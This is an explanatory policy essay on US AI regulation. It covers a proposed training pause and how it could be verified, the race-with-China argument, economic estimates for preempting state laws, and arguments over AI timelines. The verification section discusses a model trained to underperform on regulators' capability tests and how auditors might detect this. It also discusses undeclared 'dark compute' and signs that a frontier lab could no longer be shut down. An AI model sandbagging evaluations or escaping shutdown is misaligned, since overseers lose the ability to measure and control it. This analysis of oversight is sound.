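Rep. Casar rejects the reply that it is too late, saying in Grabien's video clip *Dem Rep. Casar* that "We still have time to put these rules in effect" and citing Cold War agreements as a model. Whether he is right depends on which part of the reply he is answering.

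No American law can control the models that the public has already downloaded. Some of the dangers that the bill's sponsors list, such as AI that can hack into computers and design new viruses, come from systems that already exist. A pause on training would not remove these dangers, though the bill's new department could order companies to modify such systems or take them offline. A pause is meant to stop the next generation of models, which could do more than today's. The reply that it is too late is therefore strongest if today's public models, with some further adjustment, are already close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a very short timeline makes more plausible. If the reply is right, it also defeats the case for licensing, testing before release and every other rule meant to catch a dangerous model before it spreads. It weakens the race argument too, since a country can hardly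 gain a decisive strategic advantage from capabilities that anyone can download.

Methods would keep improving during a pause, because researchers can think and run small experiments without large data centres. This would weaken any fixed computing threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds every year, a developer could match a model at the 10^25 threshold with about 3 × 10^24 operations after one year of a pause, and with about 4 × 10^22 after five. More systems would fall below the threshold as the pause went on, so this objection is weaker against a one-year halt in 2027 than against a ten-year pause. It also matters less if timelines are short, unless automated research outside the pause speeds up improvement. Rules that use a company's revenue as the threshold, such as the RAISE Act, don't have this weakness, although a small company could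 still build a dangerous model. Chip quotas also avoid some of it, because they limit large experiments as well as final training runs.

Foreign rivals are the most serious difficulty for a domestic pause. A short timeline makes it worse, because a lost year may decide who builds powerful AI first. Landes warns in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a pause without a parallel international agreement could give ground to adversaries and leave the danger in place. The AI Futures Project proposes stopping for less time than the US lead allows and hoping that China follows. This works better for a six-month pause than a two-year one, so the more time safety work needs, the more a pause depends on an international agreement. The sponsors of the bill want such an agreement, and Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. The same difficulty applies to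 licensing if each approval takes months.

### How anyone would check

The methods needed to verify a pause inside the United States largely exist. Auditors working inside the companies could check how many chips served customers and whether training had stopped, and METR already has access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. Strong penalties and legal protection for whistleblowers would give staff a reason to report cheating. The AI Futures Project considers government-backed auditors sufficient for a domestic pause, but would add software checks, such as tamper-resistant records of what code ran on a chip or zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its computing without revealing the underlying data.

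Some cheating would be harder to find, such as training a model to do badly on the tests that regulators use to measure its ability at AI research. The group thinks that auditors could catch this by training the model further on research tasks to see if its scores jumped, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance. Auditors would therefore need access to the model and to the record of how the company built it.

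International verification is much less developed. A foreign government controls its own data centres, could tamper with equipment before inspectors installed it, and might keep undeclared chips, known as "dark compute". Possible methods include taps on the networks that connect chips, and physical changes to a data centre that let it run models but not train them. The group thinks both need rapid development. It expects that governments that agreed to slow down without any preparation might each have to switch off most of their AI chips, because inspectors can more easily tell whether a data centre is running than whether it is training a model or serving customers. The cost would be enormous, because most commercial AI services would shut down too.

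A very short timeline strengthens the objection to any detailed international scheme, since nobody could develop and install the verification equipment in a few months. The objection is much weaker against a domestic pause or a crude shutdown. It is also a reason to fund work on verification now, as *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to do. According to TRT Haber, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, made a related criticism of the Sanders and Casar bill. He agreed that Congress has to move fast, but thought the sponsors had overlooked proposals for independent bodies that would verify companies' safety practices.

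### Whether the law would come after the event

A pause would take time to pass, but it could apply to companies on the day it became law, because stopping requires no technical standards. That would reduce the shortfall by the full compliance period of three to 18 months.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. President Trump could still veto the bill, and he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

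If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the strongest part of the reply is probably that a new federal statute would take too long. But that objection applies at least as strongly to licensing, compulsory audits and any other policy that needs a new federal statute, since those would also need time for compliance. Someone who uses it against a pause and then proposes a federal testing regime for 2029 has to explain why that regime would arrive in time. People who want no new rules at all don't have this problem.

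A pause might not need a new statute. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation, though some of the options may need Congress. One possibility is the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The companies could also agree on a pace. OpenAI voluntarily halted some of its training in 2026, which shows how quickly a company can stop. These routes depend on the president or the companies being willing to act, so a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of time.

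It would literally be too late for a pause once nobody could carry one out. The AI Futures Project suggests signs that would show this point had been reached, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, or the US government no longer being able to shut down a frontier AI company. Neither has happened, so a pause is still possible, but it may come too late to gain as much time as safety work needs.

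The group also proposes trials that would let a government pause sooner if it later chose to. Companies could start by setting aside 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for published safety research. Officials could vet auditors now and negotiate what the auditors would be allowed to see. Even members who doubt that aggressive slowing would help today support a moderate trial, because regulators would learn from it how to enforce a real pause.

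## The case against state laws, licensing and delay: the race with China

A pause is meant to delay US AI development by months, and licences or conflicting state laws can do so unintentionally. According to the race argument, China would use that time to get ahead.

The argument has two versions, and politicians often use both in the same speech. In the dominance version, powerful AI is near and whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. In the economic version, AI is a contest for markets, investment and productivity, and conflicting state rules handicap American companies. Only the dominance version depends on a short timeline, since complying with fifty different sets of rules costs companies money whenever AGI arrives.

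### The dominance version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument from the race with China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he dates AGI to roughly 2027. He writes that superintelligence would then mean billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

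He illustrates the effect with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be as large as the coalition's. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could be enough if progress is very fast. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and missile launchers.

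Aschenbrenner also thinks China could catch up. It can make usable AI chips, and over the previous decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the algorithms, or the finished model, from American companies with weak security. If it then took fewer precautions and faced less regulation, it could reach superintelligence first. A dictator with an obedient robot army and police force might never lose power. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead.

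These premises make delay dangerous, but he still wants the United States to be able to slow down. He wants it to have a lead of about two years so that it can "cash in" part of that lead, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems are safe. A two-month lead would leave no time for this. He mainly asks for much tighter security at AI companies, and a law requiring that would be a form of regulation. The American rules he complains about are the environmental reviews and permits that hold up power plants.

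The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a government-funded "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Congress would offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their suppliers its DX rating, which puts an order ahead of others. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation gives no date for AGI and does not ask Congress to remove any safety rules.

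The Trump administration uses the race more directly as a reason not to slow down. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors who reject the idea of a race, quotes several administration officials. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused for safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth's statement is unusually clear because it compares the two dangers, but he was discussing military systems and gave no estimate of either risk. President Trump's UN promise to "only encourage superintelligence" gives no weight to the danger of going too fast.

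### The economic version

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", combines the two versions. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem of customers, suppliers and standards takes years to build, so this claim doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate's proposed moratorium on state AI laws, wanted to "outrace" China in innovation rather than impose European-style regulation.

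Arbel and Tokson doubt that an early lead would last even in business. Customers switch easily between AI models, and companies' positions on the leaderboards change monthly. They think an American lead is worth having, but that it is no better a reason to skip ordinary cost-benefit analysis than a lead in cars or medicines would be.

The case against a patchwork of state laws rests partly on the costs to ordinary businesses. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI rules. He adds that a single California privacy rule on algorithms could cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, published on the New York State Senate's website, counters that trillion-dollar companies can easily absorb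 such costs, and that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and is still catching up.

Both sides can be right because they are describing different companies. A small firm that uses AI to screen job applicants may struggle with several states' rules, but it isn't competing to build powerful AI. The few companies that are competing to build it can afford lawyers. Evidence about small businesses therefore supports the economic version but has little bearing on the dominance version.

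### The $600 billion estimate

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Wagener counted 131 AI laws passed by state legislatures in 2025 and expected many more. He argued that state laws would force companies to build different products for different states, and that one state's liability rule could lead insurers to refuse cover across the country.

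About $39 billion of the savings would come from cheaper government contracts. Wagener estimates that the government would spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over a decade. He takes a 15 percent productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying these percentages gives 3 percent of $1.3 trillion, or $39 billion. The calculation works only if an extra fifth of all workers start using AI. If 40 percent already use it and their number grows by a fifth, only another 8 percent of the workforce benefits and the saving falls to about $16 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the whole gain on to the government as lower prices.

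The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener uses the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $659 billion that year, and assumes that the government collects 17.3 percent of the increase. But his table credits the entire gain to preemption by comparing a baseline without it to a forecast that includes all of it, as if AI would add nothing to the economy unless Congress overrode state laws. In the text, he claims only that state laws would slow adoption and push most of the benefits past 2035. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion. The estimate also leaves out any fraud, injury or discrimination that state laws would prevent.

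Six months earlier, Wagener had estimated savings of up to $269 billion in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| Assumption or result | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Rise in AI adoption with uniform rules | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on government contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
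| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled mainly because he changed how he counted growth. In May he added a flat $120 billion to GDP each year, but in November he let the addition grow every year until 2035. He called assumptions in both versions conservative.

The forecast behind the November figure also fits poorly with a short timeline. It puts GDP 1.5 percent higher in 2035, which is the effect of a useful business tool. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks superintelligence could plausibly push economic growth into the tens of percent a year. Anyone who cites the $600 billion while warning that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world is relying on two incompatible forecasts.

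### Sam Altman's two positions

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that the US government create an agency to license powerful AI models. But in May 2025 he opposed making companies get government approval before releasing a model.

OpenAI had already explained its new position in the proposals it submitted for the AI Action Plan in March 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company wanted a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government instead of "overly burdensome state laws". The Washington Times (2025) quotes OpenAI as aiming to cancel out any benefit China might get from American companies having to comply with those laws. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Fox Business that the United States was ahead in talent and chips, but China's authoritarian system had let it expand its energy supply quickly. Fortune (2025) noted the contrast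 with Altman's many earlier requests for regulation.

Opposing state laws is compatible with Altman's 2023 proposal, which was for a federal agency. But he did reverse his position on requiring approval before release. A shorter timeline can't explain that change alone, because it also brings forward the dangers that a licence is supposed to catch. Competition from China is a likelier reason. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model four months later, as Arbel and Tokson recount. By the 2025 hearing, it was easier to believe that a delay could make the United States lose its lead.

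Commercial interest could explain either position. In 2023 a licensing requirement might have kept out new competitors, and by 2025 waiting for approval might have delayed OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's later request for national safety regulation, reported by Semafor, could also reflect a preference for one federal authority over many state ones.

The race is also a weaker argument against requiring approval before release than it first appears. A company waiting for approval could still use the new model internally, including for AI research. If automated research decides who builds superintelligence first, a company whose release is delayed would lose revenue and customer feedback, but the delay wouldn't directly stop that research. The race is a stronger argument against requiring a licence to begin training, because that could delay the next model itself.

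### The fight over state laws

In 2025, supporters of preemption got a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with an exemption for criminal laws, into the House's version of a large budget bill. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the freeze, Cruz left out this exemption in the Senate. After the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, Cruz tied the freeze more closely to federal broadband grants. The think tank concluded that the new wording still amounted to a blanket ban and probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk, not just the $500 million that the bill added.

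Opponents shared Amodei's objection that no federal law would replace the state ones. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opponents' paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, also warned that the moratorium could block lawsuits over fraud, wrongful death and insurance denials. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November, members of Congress were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill, which prompted Wagener's $600 billion estimate.

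On 11 December, Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list the most "onerous" of those laws. States with laws on that list would lose access to some broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law against deception overrides state AI laws.

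The order refers to a race for "supremacy" but doesn't forecast AGI. It describes the country as still "in the earliest days of this technological revolution", which suggests a long contest. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that 50 different state regimes could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Neither the order's statements nor Sacks's depend on powerful AI arriving by 2030.

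In January 2026 Independent Women (2026) and allied organisations asked Congress for a milder measure, a temporary block on certain state AI laws while it wrote a lasting national framework.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (20 March 2026) recommends that Congress stop states, with no time limit, from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. Congress would create no new federal agency to write AI rules and would rely on existing regulators and industry standards instead. National security agencies would study frontier models and consult their developers, but the framework recommends no binding safety tests.

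The FTC (2026) published its proposed policy statement in July, reasoning that a company deceives its customers if it secretly changes its AI's answers to promote an ideology. Federal law may override a state law that forces such changes. The commission's example was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. The argument would hardly apply to California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because publishing a safety plan, as those laws require, doesn't change a model's answers. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption had free speech concerns about the plan and questioned whether it would work.

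Colorado had rewritten its law by then. Its governor signed a replacement in May 2026, based mainly on notice to consumers, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. The suits may have influenced the legislature, though no court ruled the old law invalid. Alan Butler's organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported at the end of November that the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

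The midterm elections then made broad preemption much less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats also won control of six more states, which could produce more AI laws. Even the FRONTIER Act, Trahan's House bill, is moving to floor preemption, which would let states pass stricter rules than the federal minimum.

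### Whether a two-year forecast supports a ten-year freeze

A freeze that began in mid-2025 would have lasted until mid-2035. If an American company built AGI in 2028 and the race was over by 2030, states would be unable to write rules for existing powerful AI for another five years, although the reason for the freeze had gone. If the race was still undecided in 2035, a few months' delay in 2026 would have mattered much less than the dominance version implies.

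If forecasts are wrong and AGI arrives in 2032, a ten-year freeze on state laws would still cover the race, but so would a three-year freeze if Congress renewed it. Opponents of state laws would have to persuade Congress to extend the shorter freeze, while states would have to persuade it to end the longer one early. Congress has struggled to pass any major AI law, so whichever side needs a new vote will probably lose.

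Companies might also want a decade of stable rules before investing in data centres and products that take years to pay off. This is a better reason for a long freeze, but it is part of the economic version of the argument and applies at least as well if AGI is decades away. People who expect AGI later therefore have a stronger case for a ten-year freeze than people who expect it soon.

The moratorium was also broader than the dominance version of the argument could justify. Laws on political deepfakes or on insurers' use of algorithms barely slow the training of a frontier model. The race could justify blocking only laws that hold up frontier developers, such as a state licensing requirement for training. The White House's proposed ban on state regulation of AI development fits the argument better, although it would also block rules that delay developers very little.

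Finally, a state law can slow a developer only if it takes effect early enough. If another state passed an audit law on the Illinois schedule in mid-2027, audits would begin around the start of 2029. Freezing that law would save no audit time for a company that builds powerful AI in 2028. Companies may prepare before a law takes effect, or act more cautiously if they expect lawsuits, so the freeze could still help them. But because lawmaking is slow, new state laws are unlikely to make the US lose the race with China, just as they are unlikely to regulate powerful AI in time.

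## The case that powerful AI is far off and frontier rules are premature

Some opponents of frontier regulation expect powerful AI, or its large effects on society, to take decades. They reject the assumption, shared by the race argument and the case for early rules, that powerful AI may arrive within a few years. They think licences and limits on training would burden people today to prevent a danger that may never appear in the expected form.

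Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, gave the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually, and they expect people to stay in control of it. They do not predict that progress will stall, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they wrote that the effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". One breakthrough or one disappointing model would therefore not settle whether they are right.

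### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often call "AI progress". Researchers develop methods, companies turn those methods into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications and rearrange their work around them. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gives an example in which companies built large language models (a method) into AI code editors (an application), and individuals have begun to use these editors to make their own simple apps (adoption).

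Each stage has its own limits on speed, and where mistakes are dangerous, the main limit is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, because it is hard to anticipate how a more complex model will fail. The medical software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already recognized the condition.

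Applications also need real-world experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of badly driving cars on the road.

Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The same research estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies an hour of work with AI was about 25 percent more productive. If better models doubled that hourly gain and people used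 AI for the same share of their hours, the total would be at most 1.75 points. Large economic effects would require people to use AI for far more of their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months aren't evidence of rapid adoption, because most of them were curious early adopters. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day.

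These limits apply best to hospitals, banks and factories. They apply much less to an AI company that uses a new model in its own research, since it needs no customers, regulator's approval or retrained workforce. They hardly apply to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without slow organisational adoption. The Hugging Face attack also counts against their claim that risks come mainly from deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out.

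### Resilience instead of control over who builds models

Since attackers don't have to wait, Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument about misuse. They note that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. For example, a marketing department or a fraudster could send the same persuasive email. Spam filters, browser protections and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from a shock and recover from it.

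The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, tries to limit how many people can get powerful AI. Its tools include licences to build models, bans on models that anyone can download, and export controls. They argue that governments would have to enforce these limits ever more harshly as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. If most products relied on a few approved models, attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Once someone leaked or stole a model, a country that had relied on keeping it secret would have little other protection.

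They object partly on grounds of legitimacy, holding that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also reject the usual expected-value justification for such restrictions, in which a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe with value U counts as 0.1 × U. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there is no record of past AI takeovers, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues draw a different lesson from this uncertainty, noting that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would do great damage.

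Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because more research could show that the true risk is zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison works only if research can settle the question about AI before the danger arrives. Astronomers had seven years, while people who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 think researchers have about a year. So the advice to study the risk first depends partly on a long timeline, even though Narayanan and Kapoor say the speed of progress in methods matters little.

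Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about jobs but not about safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release. They answer that a rule is more extraordinary the more it guards against harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and later dropped most of those limits. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

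Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest practical point is that restrictions may give defenders very little time. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so schools, hospitals and power grids need defences that will still work when attackers have the same abilities. But a few months are useful if defenders use them well, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing models before release could help for this reason. Resilience of this kind also needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and they admit that the US government is bad at providing either. If Congress doesn't fund it, opposing restrictions on models could leave the public with neither kind of protection.

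### LeCun and Sacks

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, expects slower progress because he doubts the method behind language models. He thinks they learn from text, which contains little of what a child learns by watching and touching the world, and can't plan reliably because they produce an answer one piece at a time. He wants researchers to build "world models", which would learn from video and other data to predict the consequences of actions.

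He has illustrated the weakness with a calculation. If a model has a probability e of making an error at each step, an answer of n steps has no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is about 37 percent after 100 steps and less than 1 percent after 500. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. METR has found that models can complete increasingly long tasks, which suggests that developers have reduced the error rate, trained models to recover from errors, or both.

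LeCun has compared rules for superintelligence to rules written in 1925 for transatlantic jets, which nobody had yet invented. He prefers that governments regulate products and not research. If he is right about language models, a computing threshold such as 10^26 operations may cover models that can never become dangerous in the way lawmakers fear.

While at the White House, David Sacks cited slower progress as evidence against "doomers", his word for people who warn of catastrophe. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on social media that they had predicted one leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same and kept overtaking one another.

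This is evidence against a runaway lead for one company. It is much weaker evidence about whether all the companies are advancing quickly, since they could stay close together at any speed. Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the inference from one release. When many readers embraced their essay after GPT-5 disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it.

Sacks's view also fits awkwardly with the dominance version of the race argument, which depends on a lead that grows until no rival can catch up. He could still want to beat China for markets and influence, the goals in the economic version, without believing that superintelligence is near.

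### How long a "long" timeline now is

Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that human-level AI might be 10 or 20 years away, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that in 2016 one writer used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had just over a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. In the subtitle of her essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, she calls the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "jarring".

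LeCun illustrates her point. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which would have been a short timeline in 2016. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines. His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is 20 years from 2025, about the upper end of the old "short" range.

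The timelines of the two most prominent camps overlap. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, a range that ends in about 2035. The group also disputed that powerful AI would spread slowly once it existed and that people could control a system with the wrong goals. Someone who agreed with the group on those two points but expected powerful AI in 2035 would still have strong reasons to want frontier rules.

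Calling frontier rules premature is therefore a weaker claim than it was a decade ago. If human-level AI is ten years away, a legislature can wait a few years for better evidence, but not indefinitely, because a legislative process as long as the EU's would take half of that time.

### The evidence from 2026

Recent progress in methods is the best evidence against long timelines. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within two years of a test's release. Todd found that most forecasters have underestimated progress. Both findings count against the claim that language models are about to stop improving.

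Benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness, though. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and the easiest work to score is seldom the most important. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, which mostly tests recall of legal knowledge. Lawyers also have to choose strategies, and there is no answer key for choices on which experts could reasonably disagree. Naam's data from real work at OpenAI and Google raise a similar doubt about METR's task horizons.

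Kapoor and Narayanan have since worked on measuring this gap. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they and their coauthors want developers to measure an AI agent's reliability separately, because it has lagged behind accuracy. An agent that completes a task nine times in ten is accurate on average, but a company can't leave it unsupervised if nobody knows which attempt will fail.

Economic data still suggest that adoption is slow. Thompson, who worries more about AI's dangers than Narayanan and Kapoor do, observed in May 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI, employment and wages were rising. But national averages can hide losses in small groups, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note heavy job losses among copywriters and translators.

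The most important evidence is about AI's effect on AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. For most of 2026, sceptics of short timelines could reasonably reply that nobody had shown a sustained speed-up in research. METR weakened this reply in October, when it assessed Anthropic and estimated that progress had roughly doubled.

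The speed-up may not last, though, and even a constant doubling of speed would only halve the wait for superintelligence. A milestone 20 years away at the old pace would arrive in 10. Reaching it in one or two years would require the speed-up itself to keep growing.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI has so far taken over coding and simple experiments, while people still choose which problems matter and invent new designs. Even if AI learned to do all of that, a shortage of computing power might slow progress again. He also thinks a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate who has never had a job. He estimates that such a system could take from six months to 20 years to match senior staff, depending on the occupation.

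The evidence supports slow economic effects much better than it supports slow progress in capabilities, so it is a better reason to delay policies for mass unemployment than to delay rules against the theft or misuse of models.

Ord puts the deadline for solving alignment at 2038 but can't rule out that it is nine months away. In Wiblin's account of the interview, Ord warns that uncertainty does not justify choosing the most convenient date. He wants governments to hedge against the early arrival of powerful AI and to start on treaties and institutions that take many years to build.

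To make such disagreements easier to settle, Narayanan proposes in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that people with different worldviews agree on a set of indicators and then judge which worldview the results fit better. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who expects faster progress, suggests transfer learning as one indicator, meaning whether a model trained on one kind of task becomes good at others. If skills transfer well, companies need much less slow, real-world experience in each industry.

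### The rules that long timelines support

Long timelines have often been an argument for regulation. Toner recalls that people who thought advanced AI was distant wanted governments to deal with bias, surveillance and poor working conditions instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think such problems matter more than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. They want stronger social safety nets and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They also suggest that governments oversee negotiations between AI companies and publishers, because publishers are too weak to bargain alone.

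Some who think frontier rules are premature still credit regulators with making companies compete on safety. Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence after safety problems. The regulator was judging a product already on the road, which differs from licensing the research behind it. They also see some value in liability, which makes a company pay for harm it has caused. But victims may struggle to prove that an AI system was responsible, and fear of lawsuits could discourage useful products.

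A legal scholar's review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. This makes "AI as normal technology" a poor defence of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have frozen many of the laws that matter most if powerful AI is far away. It also gives little support for repealing SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection however AI develops.

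People who think AI is far from normal can also oppose frontier licensing. Toner's newsletter, *Rising Tide*, published a post calling nonproliferation the wrong approach to AI misuse a few days after her post on how short timelines have become. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policy conclusions may still be right, because the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. This is a version of the race argument, so critics of licensing may have either long or short timelines.

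### The charge of using both timelines at once

Some critics suspect that AI companies describe powerful AI as near when they want investment and as distant when lawmakers propose rules. Companies do have an incentive to do this, because investors pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work, while legislators are less likely to regulate one that makes useful software.

Belsunces Gonçalves's theory of AGI hype does not require companies to change their forecasts. A company can tell both investors and lawmakers that AGI is near, and use the race with China to argue against rules. The public record fits this better than the idea that companies change their forecasts. Hassabis has publicly given early dates while warning against bad regulation, and Altman did not claim that AI had become more distant when he reversed his position on licensing.

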